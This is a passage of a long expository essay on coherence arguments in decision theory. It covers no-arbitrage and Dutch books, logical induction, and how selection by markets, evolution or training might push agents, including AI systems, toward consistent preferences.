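The equivalence does not make either property more fundamental, as with a triangle's equal sides and equal angles. Nau's use of "primal" and "dual" illustrates this. In linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing under constraints, every problem (the primal) has a partner called its dual. In *Research Summary*, Nau calls the avoidance of arbitrage "primal" and expected utility "dual" because the first concerns observable quantities of money and goods. In the linear programs that accompany the 2025 book, the search for probabilities and utilities is the primal problem and the search for arbitrage is the dual. The swap does not affect the results, since each problem is the dual of the other.

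Economists also argue in the opposite direction, from rationality to the absence of sure profit. *Arbitrage and Equilibrium*, an online page on financial theory, quotes Philip Dybvig and Stephen Ross as saying that the absence of arbitrage "follows from individual rationality of a single agent". Anyone who prefers more money to less would want to repeat a riskless profit without limit, so prices that allowed such a profit could not be in equilibrium.

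The case for putting no-arbitrage first therefore has to come from outside the theorem. Nau argues that trades can be observed and beliefs cannot, and that avoiding a sure loss requires less of people than having a complete set of probabilities and utilities. These are good reasons to start measurement from no-arbitrage, but they don't show that it comes first in explanation, just as a doctor can define a fever by a thermometer reading without thinking that the reading makes the patient ill. A better argument is that the same requirement extends from one agent to many, because a group can be exposed to a sure loss even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

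### From one person to markets and games

Suppose one person will pay 60 cents for the ticket on rain and another will pay 50 cents for the ticket on no rain. A bookmaker who sells to both still makes 10 cents whether or not it rains. Christensen limited his argument to a single set of beliefs because of cases like this, in which two people merely disagree. Nau and McCardle treat the pair as one "representative agent" who accepts any gamble that either member accepts. The distributions that fit this agent are the ones that fit both members. No distribution does, because the first person's gamble requires q to be at least 0.6 and the second's requires it to be at most 0.5. The pair is therefore open to arbitrage.

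The problem is that the two missed a trade with each other. If the first person had bought a rain ticket from the second for 55 cents, each would have ended up 5 cents better off than by dealing with the bookmaker, whether or not it rained. The bookmaker's profit equals the total gain they missed.

Nau and McCardle extend this idea to an economy with many goods, one of which is money. An arbitrage opportunity is a series of acceptable trades that extracts money from the group without adding to its stock of anything else. No such opportunity exists if and only if there are prices at which nobody wants to sell what they have in order to buy more of something else. Economists call an allocation Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Nau and McCardle regard this as the same condition as no arbitrage, at least as far as one can tell from the trades people say they will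 accept. Their proof does not assume that anyone's preferences are complete or transitive. Individuals will appear to maximize utility whatever their real motives are. Nau and McCardle add that people come to appear this way by adapting to markets with arbitrageurs, but the theorem does not depend on that causal claim.

The same method applies to games, where the result of each player's move depends on the others' moves. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extend the no-arbitrage axiom to players who reveal their payoffs by accepting small bets. Suppose a player chooses move A when move B is available. Given what the player expected the others to do, A must have looked at least as good as B. The player should therefore accept a small bet that applies only if A is played and pays in proportion to A's payoff minus B's. If B would have had a higher payoff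 whatever the others did, the bet is certain to lose, and an observer who takes the other side makes a riskless profit.

An outcome is jointly coherent if it gives the observer no such profit. Nau and McCardle proved that the jointly coherent outcomes are exactly those that have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over combinations of moves such that a player who learns only their own move has no reason to change it. In one well-known game, a man would rather go to a boxing match and a woman to the ballet, but both would rather go out together than apart. Tossing a coin to decide where both will go is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, the more common standard, which requires the players to randomize independently.

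The side bets in this argument usually don't exist. Nau and McCardle reply that if the players cannot imagine a market in such bets, they probably don't know one another's probabilities and payoffs precisely, as game theorists commonly assume they do. This is a good answer to those theorists, but it doesn't give players who know much less about each other a reason to care about the imaginary observer.

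### Why market prices do not reveal beliefs

The distribution that makes a set of prices arbitrage-free need not be anyone's opinion. What a person will pay for a ticket depends on how likely they think it is to win, but also on how much they would value the money if it did. The second factor is the marginal utility of money, meaning the extra utility of one more dollar, and for most people it falls as they get richer. A risk-neutral probability combines the two. To find it, multiply the person's probability for each state by their marginal utility of money in that state, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

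π(s) = p(s)·u′(w(s)) / Σₜ p(t)·u′(w(t))

Here p(s) is the person's probability for state s, w(s) is their wealth in that state, and u′ is marginal utility. The name is used because someone with no aversion to risk whose beliefs matched these probabilities would find the prices fair.

Nau and McCardle give the example of a manager who can borrow or lend at 8 percent and can buy a share for $20. In a year the share will be worth $36 if conditions are good and $12 if they are bad. Since $20 would grow to $21.60 at the riskless rate, the risk-neutral probability of good conditions must satisfy 36π + 12(1 − π) = 21.60, which gives 0.4. The manager's own probability is 0.5, so the share looks like a good investment, and with the utility function that Nau and McCardle assume, the manager buys 3.38 shares. The manager is then richer in good conditions than in bad ones, and an extra dollar in good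 conditions is worth only two thirds as much as one in bad conditions. The manager stops buying at this point because weighting the two equal probabilities by the relative value of a dollar gives 0.4 and 0.6, which are the risk-neutral probabilities.

A second manager with the same attitude to risk who put the probability at 0.7 would buy about 10.4 shares, and one who put it at 0.4 would buy none. All three would then have a risk-neutral probability of 0.4, so an observer who saw only the price could not tell their beliefs apart. Knowing how many shares each held would not be enough to identify their beliefs either, because someone with twice the first manager's tolerance for risk and a belief of about 0.45 would also hold 3.38 shares.

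Yet the risk-neutral probability is the right one for pricing, even though the first manager does not believe it. Suppose the manager can buy a license that will be worth $67.68 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. A common method is to average these amounts using the manager's own probability of 0.5, then discount at 20 percent, the expected return on the share. This gives a value of $28.20. But the manager could get the same payoffs for $25.07 by borrowing $31.33 and buying 2.82 shares. The risk-neutral probability also gives a value of $25.07. Paying $28.20 would therefore waste more than three dollars, even though a credence of 0.5 is not incoherent.

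In a market that is free of arbitrage and has a security for every contingency, everyone's risk-neutral probabilities must agree. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, who studied how to measure people's probabilities, called this result "startling and unreasonable" because it makes true beliefs so hard to find out. Nau and McCardle don't see this as a problem, since they think risk-neutral probabilities, which mix belief with attitude to risk, are enough to describe how people behave. In the 2025 book, Nau adds that the market's distribution is not even an average of what investors believe.

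This weakens any inference from good prices to good beliefs. Imagine an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain who always divides both by their sum before quoting a price. The agent will offer 50 cents for either ticket, and nobody will be able to exploit it. Christensen and de Finetti accept the same theorem, but Christensen would still fault the agent's beliefs, while de Finetti would say that its probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and find nothing to criticize.

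### What the theorem assumes

De Finetti called the assumption that prices add up "the foundation of the whole treatment". Without it, the argument fails at the first step, because the person with $4 and a bus to catch can accept either of two bets alone but not both together.

Nau and McCardle protect the assumption by keeping the stakes too small to affect what a person thinks of other bets. This is also their answer to the economist Menahem Yaari, who argued in 1985 that people can avoid Dutch books only by being neutral toward risk. Someone who dislikes large risks can still behave at small stakes as if neutral toward risk under some probability distribution, provided that their preferences change smoothly with wealth. But small stakes also mean small losses, so a bookmaker who wants to win a large amount has to repeat the bets. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent's preferences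 will remain unchanged as its money runs out.

Money also matters, because everyone wants more of it and an observer can collect it. Expected utility theory in its general form deals with personal experiences, such as a holiday in Cardiff, and Nau points out that irrational preferences between these need not have material consequences. The publisher's description of the 2025 book sums up its standard for handling money as "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked". The first half of this advice is about waste and the second is about exploitation. The no-arbitrage axiom concerns only a profit for an outside observer, so it does not cover wasted effort that benefits nobody.

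The theorem also applies to only one moment at a time. It constrains an agent's price today for a bet that is called off unless some condition holds, but Nau stresses that it does not constrain how the agent changes its prices after learning something. It also assumes that the agent knows which states are possible. That is reasonable for rain, but not for the person with a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem, who treats an impossible state as possible.

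### Limits on computation

Checking for every possible sure loss is hard even with a finite list of statements. If the statements are built from n basic ones, there can be up to 2ⁿ states to consider, more than a billion when n is 30. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, cites results from 1988 and 1991 showing that deciding whether credences in logically related statements are coherent is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose positive answers are easy to verify, and no known method solves them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that estimates made with limited computing power cannot be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following them also takes computation.

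It is much easier to be safe from a limited class of traders. If each trader can combine bets on at most k statements, for some fixed k, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the number of statements, and a computer can check them all. For example, the agent with credences of 0.3 in Ann, 0.3 in Bob and 0.5 in "Ann or Bob" is safe from a trader who only compares statements with their negations, as long as its credences in each statement and that statement's negation add up to 1. A trader must be able to combine all three statements to collect the 10 cents.

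Dragonevskiy also restates a known result about the size of such losses. If the trader may buy or sell only one ticket's worth in total, split among the three statements, the largest sure profit is 3⅓ cents. The agent could make its credences coherent by lowering each of the first two by 3⅓ percentage points and raising the third by the same amount. Smaller changes would not be enough. In general, the largest sure profit under this limit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest change to any one credence.

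### Logical induction

Logical induction, a theory of reasoning about mathematics, replaces the requirement to avoid every sure loss with a weaker one that a computer can meet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that sets prices each day for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a public list.

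A trader is a rule for what to buy and sell each day, given that day's prices and all earlier ones. It is efficiently computable if computing its strategy for day n takes time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems published so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over time, its possible losses by this measure never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit.

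For instance, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader may be down 50 cents for each day so far, but from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B can be proved, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

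A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. This criterion is weaker than de Finetti's because it permits a limited sure profit. The prices on any given day may be incoherent, as long as no trader can keep making money from such mistakes.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates the efficiently computable traders, keeps each within a budget, and merges them into a single trading firm that would exploit the prices if any one of the traders could. Each day the algorithm in effect raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell until the adjustments stop. At that point the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough to limit the firm's gain on day n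 to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The gains total at most a dollar, so neither the firm nor any of the traders exploits the reasoner.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that a small change in price never makes a trader's order jump. For example, suppose a statement is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above, no price would be stable. If the trader's orders must change gradually, there is a price between those at which the trader buys and sells where the trader does neither.

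Coherence follows from the criterion in two steps. First, every price must settle. If the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high each time and make at least 20 cents on every round. Second, the settled prices must obey the laws of probability. A theorem must settle at a dollar, because if it settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make about 10 cents a day by buying it. A statement that has been disproved must settle at zero for the same reason. If two statements exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" must approach the sum of their prices. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one every day, as the bettor did with Ann and Bob. The full proofs use traders whose orders change gradually instead.

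Unlike in de Finetti's theorem, the implication here runs in only one direction, because a reasoner can be right about every theorem in the limit and still be exploitable. Suppose a reasoner prices every statement at zero until it finds a proof, and then at $1. It will eventually price every theorem correctly. But if a program can quickly generate a series of theorems that take longer and longer to prove, a logical inductor learns to give them high prices well before their proofs are found. The first reasoner never does, so it is not a logical inductor and some efficient trader can exploit it.

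This is the best argument for putting no-arbitrage first. We cannot expect a reasoner with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability every day, but it can avoid being exploited without limit, and if it does, it becomes coherent in the long run. The argument is weaker for a reasoner with a finite life because, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. They also call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a given task will need.

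### Agents that choose

Logical inductors set prices but don't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a related standard for agents that do. For each decision in a sequence, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and forecasts the reward.

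The standard requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps forecasting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must also have tested it repeatedly, and the total reward from those tests must have fallen further and further short of what the hypothesis forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on distant binary digits of π. In each round the agent can take either the digit, which pays 1 or 0, or a sure payment x that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and correctly forecasts x, so after a while the agent cannot estimate less than x. Another always recommends the digit and forecasts slightly less than ½. If the agent cannot predict the digits, they will pay ½ on average when it tests this hypothesis, which is more than the forecast. So the agent's estimate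 must approach at least the larger of ½ and x. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much, which requires taking the digit when x is below ½ and the payment when x is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

One algorithm that meets the standard runs an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bid determines the agent's choice and its estimate of the reward. The winning hypothesis pays its bid out of a simulated account and collects the reward, and no hypothesis can bid more than its account holds. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of funds, but small allowances ensure that they get tested again.

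If such an agent can easily identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward in each round, its long-run average reward will be no lower than the average of those guarantees. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. They derive this immunity from the rules for testing hypotheses rather than assuming it. They leave open whether the standard can be modified to imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have.

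In both theories, the protection is relative to a class of opponents or hypotheses. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders' computing time would produce a faster but less capable reasoner. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within some time limit cannot itself be computable within that limit. If coherence means offering no sure profit, a reasoner with limited computing power can therefore be coherent against some traders but not against more powerful ones, even though the laws of probability are the same whoever is trading.

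## The view that coherence is what selection leaves behind

A trader who has never heard of de Finetti may still quote prices that nobody can exploit, and an animal may choose consistently among foods without knowing what consistency is. On the selection-first view, such agents come about because incoherence is a disadvantage, so selection works against it. Neither a norm of rationality nor a theorem about prices explains how they come about.

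Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a short version of the argument. Cyclic preferences cost an agent money, so competition may select for agents that behave as if they were maximizing something, even if nobody designed them to. In the 1950s, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman made a similar argument about firms.

The strongest version of this explanation assumes only that agents behave differently and gain or lose as a result. They don't have to notice conflicts among their preferences or accept that such conflicts are a mistake. The same account therefore applies to firms, bacteria and computer programs. It also predicts that incoherence should survive wherever it does agents little harm.

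### Waste that no trader can collect

In an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI risk researchers publish, one user suggested that coherence comes from some agent taking the resources that others waste. Arbitrageurs do this in markets, and a money pump does it to someone with cyclic preferences. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, replied that he usually thinks about waste in general. He asks whether a system's parts, or its choices at different times and in different circumstances, could be rearranged to improve one result without making another worse. If they could, the system is wasting something, and exploitation is a special case of that waste.

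Wentworth's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which cannot sign contracts or choose between arbitrary trades. If it wastes energy, the energy probably escapes as heat. To collect that energy, another agent would have to rebuild the cell's metabolism, which is very different from trading with the cell.

The other user answered that the pressure on *E. coli* to be efficient comes partly from other organisms that take advantage of its waste. Exploitation might then produce coherence across successive versions of a design, even if not within a single version. The user admitted that this might look like an attempt to rescue the original idea.

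The answer is right about successive versions, but it stretches the meaning of exploitation. A money pump needs a victim who accepts every trade, but an efficient bacterium can outcompete a wasteful one without interacting with it, by turning the same sugar into more offspring. If the two strains start out equally common and the wasteful one leaves 1% fewer descendants per generation, there will be one wasteful cell for every hundred efficient ones after about 458 generations. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth, so this could take less than a week, without any cell changing its metabolism.

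Waste is therefore the better starting point for a theory of selection. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) calls the absence of Dutch books "downstream" of Pareto optimality, because a Dutch book is one kind of waste, a way for an agent to lose something and gain nothing. This ordering is logical, from the general case to a special one, and doesn't imply that markets had to eliminate other kinds of waste before traders could start exploiting each other.

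### Indifferent environments and exploiters

David Udell's essay *Agency and Coherence* describes how selection might work before exploiters exist, and how it might intensify once they do. Udell imagines a population of replicators, things that make copies of themselves. Each has a random set of reflexes, and each reflex turns one situation into another with some probability. One replicator might turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Another might reach a situation by an unreliable route when a more reliable one was available.

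A few replicators will happen to have reflexes that never undo each other's effects. These replicators will reach some situation S more often than their incoherent rivals. If S helps them survive or reproduce, selection will favor the reflexes that lead to it.

That condition matters because selection at this stage favors coherence only as a means to particular results. A replicator whose reflexes reliably lead to a useless situation gains nothing from being consistent, and one whose reflexes reliably lead it off a cliff would survive longer if it went in circles.

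In the second stage, some coherent replicators begin to exploit incoherent ones. In a lifeless environment, traps arise only at random, so an incoherent replicator loses only when it happens to fall into one. A coherent replicator can look for incoherent ones and set traps for them, because it gains resources from their mistakes.

Udell concludes that machine learning usually puts less pressure on a model to be coherent than a world full of scheming rivals would. Developers usually train a model alone in what Udell calls a "solipsistic" world, where it receives data and a training algorithm adjusts it to respond better. Udell adds that even this weaker pressure would add up with enough training.

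The ranking of the two pressures is plausible, but it isn't a general law. A rival that searches for weaknesses will find rare ones sooner than chance would expose them. But an environment that isn't searching for weaknesses can still do harm every time a common mistake happens, even if no rival could profit from the mistake. In a desert, for example, animals that waste water die even if no other animal drinks it.

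### What coherence costs

A reader of Udell's essay objected that the argument works only if coherence requires almost no extra resources or the tasks involve very many steps. The reader compared a coherent agent that takes 1 unit of time per step with an incoherent one that takes 0.99 units but goes wrong on 1% of its steps. According to the reader, the incoherent agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps.

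The figure is correct if we count only victories and ignore how badly the agent does when it fails. The chance of getting through 68 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%, so if a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent will win slightly more than half of 68-step races. With one more step, the chance falls just below half.

The answer changes if agents can try again. Suppose a mistake sends the agent back to the beginning. The incoherent agent then needs an average of (1/0.99ⁿ − 1)/0.01 attempted steps to complete n in a row. To complete one step, it needs about 1.01 attempts at 0.99 units of time each, which takes exactly 1 unit, the same as for the coherent agent. To complete two, it needs about 2.01 units on average, so it is already slower, and to complete 68 it needs about 97 units.

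If a mistake only means repeating the same step, the two agents tie at every length, because the incoherent one needs n/0.99 steps on average and each takes 0.99 units. The same error rate can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on how much work a mistake destroys. Selection should favor coherence most strongly in long projects where one mistake destroys all the earlier work.

The reader also pointed out that exploiters would change the calculation, but only if coherent agents had already evolved. Udell's second stage cannot begin if coherence lowers fitness too much for the first to occur. And since every real agent makes some mistakes, selection can at most make them less frequent. It will stop doing so when the next improvement would lower fitness more than the mistakes do.

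### A model of wealth shares

A simple model shows how these forces combine. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and the exploitable group loses 1% of its wealth per round relative to the coherent group. After n rounds, it has 0.99ⁿ dollars for each dollar the coherent group has. The ratio falls to one half after 69 rounds and to 1 in 100 after about 458. Reaching 1 in 100 takes about fifteen months if a round is a day, but more than 11,000 years if a round is a human generation of 25 years.

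Real agents don't meet an exploiter in every round, and coherence takes effort. Let q be the chance that an exploitable agent meets an exploiter in a given round, ℓ the share of its wealth that it then loses, and c the share of wealth that a coherent agent spends per round on staying coherent. Leaving aside the exploiters' own wealth, the ratio of exploitable to coherent wealth changes in the long run by a typical factor per round of

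(1 − ℓ)^q / (1 − c)

When the losses and costs are small, this factor is below 1 if qℓ is greater than c, so the exploitable group shrinks relative to the coherent one. If qℓ equals c, the relative sizes of the groups stay the same, and if qℓ is less than c, the exploitable group grows relative to the coherent one.

Suppose an exploiter takes 1% and coherence costs 0.1%. The table shows how the outcome depends on how often exploitable agents meet exploiters.

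| Chance of meeting an exploiter per round | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Exploitable wealth falls to 1 in 100 of coherent wealth after about 1,140 rounds |
| 1 in 10 | The two groups stay almost level |
| 1 in 20 | Coherent wealth falls to 1 in 100 of exploitable wealth after about 9,250 rounds |

In the last case, exploitation is so rare that coherent agents use more resources guarding against it than they would lose to it.

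The chance of meeting an exploiter also depends on how profitable exploitation is. Suppose exploiters approach agents at random, and each approach costs 0.2% of an average agent's wealth. An approach yields 1% of the agent's wealth if the agent is exploitable, and nothing otherwise. The average yield is therefore 1% of an average agent's wealth, multiplied by the exploitable group's share of all wealth. Once that share drops below a fifth, an approach costs more than it yields on average.

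Some exploiters then give up, and exploitable agents meet them less often. If the chance of meeting one falls below 1 in 10, the exploitable group starts to gain on the coherent group, which still uses resources to stay coherent. Once the exploitable group's share climbs back above a fifth, exploiters return. The numbers of exploiters and exploitable agents can keep rising and falling around these levels for a long time, much as those of predators and prey do. Even if coherence took no resources, exploiters who live on exploitable agents would stop before they had removed them all.

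Exploiters can avoid this limit if they can tell who is exploitable before approaching them, or if they have another income and exploit people on the side. A grocer who occasionally overcharges confused customers will stay in business even when few customers are confused.

Waste that involves no exploiter has no such limit. A bacterium that burns too much sugar loses as much when wasteful cells are rare as when they are common. If incoherent agents also lose an average share w of their wealth per round to their surroundings, coherent agents gain ground when qℓ + w is greater than c. When w alone is greater than c, they gain ground even if nobody exploits anyone. This is another reason to base the selection-first view on waste, which can keep removing incoherent agents after exploitation has stopped.

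New incoherent agents may also keep arriving. The first version of the model had a steady 1% loss and free coherence. If one dollar in every thousand of coherent wealth also passes to an exploitable heir each round, the exploitable group's share of wealth settles at 10%, where its losses to exploiters balance its inheritances. An observer would find plenty of incoherence even though selection had worked against it throughout.

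AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes a similarly modest claim about advanced AI. Coherence arguments suggest a "non-zero pressure" toward coherence, provided the system has some goals to begin with, but don't imply that such systems must be coherent. In the model, a pressure of 1% per round is non-zero, but it can take centuries to produce coherence, and a small disadvantage to being coherent can cancel it.

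### Selection theorems

Wentworth proposed a research program to make arguments of this kind precise. A selection theorem, in his sense, is a result about what sort of agent natural selection, machine learning, economic competition or a similar process will produce in a broad class of environments. Such a result might concern what the agent's goals are about, whether it has an internal model of the world, or how its parts fit together.

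Such a theorem need not refer to selection and might show only that any agent of one kind follows a dominated strategy. Wentworth then expects selection to favor the better strategy, "all else equal". He classifies the Dutch book theorem and other coherence theorems this way. But in the model above, all else is equal only when c is zero. The theorem can be correct and the agent with the better strategy can still lose, if finding or carrying out that strategy takes too many resources.

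In a comment on the proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed other assumptions that the argument needs. The agent must value some resource, such as money, only for what it can do with it. An agent that enjoyed trading for its own sake might pay to go around a cycle and think the money well spent. Something must also select against agents that waste the resource. Many of the proofs also assume that the agent has no internal state, meaning no memory or mood that affects what it wants, but humans have both. Wentworth agreed that the existing theorems assume too much to apply to humans, and wanted the program to produce better ones.

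Shah also mentioned the example of the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet. Suppose that in each round all agents may bet any share of their wealth, at even odds, on the same coin, which comes up heads 60% of the time. An agent that wants to maximize its expected wealth will bet everything on heads every round, since each bet raises its expected wealth by 20%. The first tails will ruin it, and it has only a 0.6% chance of getting through ten rounds without one. An agent that bets a fifth of its wealth each time, as the Kelly criterion recommends, never goes broke and typically grows its wealth by about 2% a round.

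The agent that bets everything may be coherent, since its preferences can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory with utility equal to money. Selection removes it anyway and keeps the agent that bets as if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. The axioms allow either utility function, but selection favors one. So a population's coherence doesn't prove that selection favored coherence itself.

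The result also depends on all the agents sharing the same luck. If each agent had its own coin and enough agents bet everything, the few lucky ones would together hold more than all the cautious ones after ten rounds. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies shared luck to AI in a model where all the copies of an AI agent face the same situation in each generation. Selection then favors whatever behavior maximizes the long-run growth of their population. Each copy's own preferences matter only through their effect on that growth.

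Even if a coherent design would do best, selection may never find it. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth suggests that the most important theorems will be about designs that are "broad" and "robust". A design is broad if most small changes to it do little harm, and robust if it still works when the environment changes slightly. Natural selection moves in small steps, so it cannot reach a design surrounded by bad ones. For example, an animal might have a set of reflexes that sometimes sends it in a circle. If each reflex also helps it escape predators, losing any one could be worse than going in circles, even though replacing all of them at once would be an improvement.

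Wentworth also gives a reason why selection might produce agents that are coherent in situations their ancestors never met. If selection fixes a response in advance, that response has to serve in every environment the agent might encounter. When the best response varies with something the agent can observe, an agent that works out its response on the spot will do better. Such an agent might avoid going in circles in an unfamiliar place because it can see where its actions lead, while an agent with fixed reflexes would avoid it only by luck.

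This is still more a research program than a body of results. Thomas Kwa thinks any argument from coherence should reduce to an argument about selection. A couple of years after the proposal, he wrote that he had seen little research on such theorems and wondered whether they were too hard for the field at that point.

### Removal, redesign and learning

"Selection" in these arguments covers several ways that coherence can increase. In the town whose bookmakers once posted incoherent odds, the worst of them might go bankrupt. New shops might copy the odds of the most successful old ones. Or a bookmaker who had lost money to the same gambler three times might correct the odds. Someone looking only at the town's average odds would see the same improvement in each case.

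*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes a similar distinction for AI. An incoherent system might reform itself, the process that produces such systems might change, or more coherent systems might outcompete it. These can happen together but have different requirements.

Removal can increase coherence only if agents already differ in how coherent they are. If every bookmaker in town makes the same mistake, gamblers can ruin them all, and no bookmaker with better odds will be left. Removal also tests agents only in the situations that arise. A bookmaker with good odds on horses and absurd odds on chess will stay in business as long as no one bets on chess.

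*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system that combines removal with redesign, which adds new variants. A population of AI agents, each running on a language model with its own instructions, bids in auctions. Agents that keep contributing to successful work accumulate wealth, and the system periodically makes new agents by slightly altering rich ones. Agents can lose wealth by being unhelpful or inactive, and may also have to pay rent. The system replaces any agent whose wealth falls below zero with new variants. It sets each new agent's first bid so that it is certain to win, which guarantees the agent at least one trial.

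Under selection by wealth, a good design with no money may never get to show what it can do, and the guaranteed trial addresses this weakness. But the rules reward contributions to the work and don't test for coherence, so an agent with cyclic preferences would go bankrupt only if those preferences affected how it did its tasks.

An agent can become coherent by learning from its losses, which requires no rivals or descendants. The coffee drinker who has paid three cents to end up with the same cup may notice the missing money and refuse the next swap. Nau and McCardle had this kind of adaptation in mind when they wrote that Bayesians are made, not born. Learning can be much faster than the removal of exploitable agents, since one loss may be enough, but the agent has to notice the loss and trace it to the right cause. A drinker who concludes only that this trader is dishonest has learned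 something useful but still has cyclic preferences.

Training a neural network falls in between. A training algorithm replaces one version of the network with a slightly different one that scores better, so coherence can increase across versions, as it does in *E. coli*. But usually there is only one network at a time, and it doesn't compete with its predecessors. A commenter on Wentworth's second essay called this "selection without competition" and contrasted it with financial markets, where the traders who set prices have been through many rounds of selection for higher returns.

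To predict what an agent will do next, it helps to know which of these processes made it coherent. A coherent trader who survived while a thousand others went bankrupt may just be lucky, with habits that happen to suit the market of the past ten years. A trader who has learned why cyclic preferences lose money can apply the lesson elsewhere. We can't tell from a trader's success which kind they are.

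### What selection approaches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, combines selection with the idea that coherence comes first. Udell opens with a passage by Yudkowsky about someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. An "outer optimizer", a process such as evolution or training that shapes an agent from outside, can train the agent out of losing apples this way, which also makes the agent's many small habits consistent with one another. Yudkowsky describes the result as an imperfect shadow of a higher structure, which he identifies with utility.

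He compares this to arithmetic. A person can work through a long series of sums and reach a true statement about numbers by following the rules at each step, without checking each step against all the numbers there are. In the same way, an agent whose habits fit together locally can behave roughly as if it had a utility function without containing one.

On this account, selection explains why particular agents are coherent, but it doesn't create the standard they approach. Similarly, competition may explain why shopkeepers add up bills correctly, but not why seven and five make twelve. Yudkowsky's position is therefore compatible with the selection-first answer to the causal question, but it also gives the structure of coherence an independent role. If that structure exists regardless of the outer optimizer, it can explain why markets, evolution and machine learning might all push agents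 in the same direction.

The weakest part of the comparison with arithmetic is its assumption of a single structure to approach, since there may be several ways to avoid waste but seven and five have only one correct sum. Yudkowsky argues that a dozen theorems point to utility and that people who looked for alternatives have found none. But EJT found that the theorems usually cited don't show that agents with preferential gaps must be wasteful, so an outer optimizer might remove waste without removing the gaps.

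Requiring a complete and transitive ranking does not determine which ranking to have. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by Yudkowsky, considers someone who keeps paying for taxis between cities because their preferences about where to be are cyclic. To avoid the wasted fares, the person needs a consistent ranking of the cities, but any consistent ranking will do, whether it puts Berkeley above or below San Francisco.

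*Contra “Strong Coherence”* uses evolution as evidence that selection need not produce a fixed utility function. Fear, play, friendship and love probably spread among mammals because they helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Yet mammals seem to value these things for their own sake, and what they value can change with experience. If a process as long and severe as evolution left humans with such malleable values, we shouldn't assume that selection will give other agents a single permanent goal.

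This is good evidence against the idea that selected agents must pursue whatever selected them. It is weaker evidence against coherence, since an agent can value many things for their own sake and still rank every combination of them. Even on the essay's account, people avoid dominated strategies when they act on their current values. But changes in those values can still leave them worse off. A child who swaps ten books for a toy, and years later swaps the toy for six books, has lost four books without making a trade that seemed bad at the time.

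## Whether every incoherent agent can be exploited

All three views assume some link between incoherence and loss. If incoherent agents could always avoid exploitation, a Dutch book would be a poor symptom of inconsistency, safety from sure loss would be a poor definition of coherence, and selection against exploitation would remove few incoherent agents. Whether the link holds depends on which axiom an agent violates and how it responds to a series of offers.

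### Agents that see the trades coming

The coffee drinker prefers cup A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose they start with A, and a trader offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B at a price of one cent. If they judge each swap alone, they accept all three and end up with the cup they started with and one cent less. Call this outcome A-minus.

A drinker who knows the offers in advance can reason backward from the last one, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) show in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. At the third offer, the drinker would take A-minus, which they prefer to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A-minus, so the drinker would refuse it and keep C, which they prefer. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, which they prefer to A, so they make that one free swap and stop. By using this method, called backward induction, the drinker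 avoids the simple pump even though their preferences are still cyclic.

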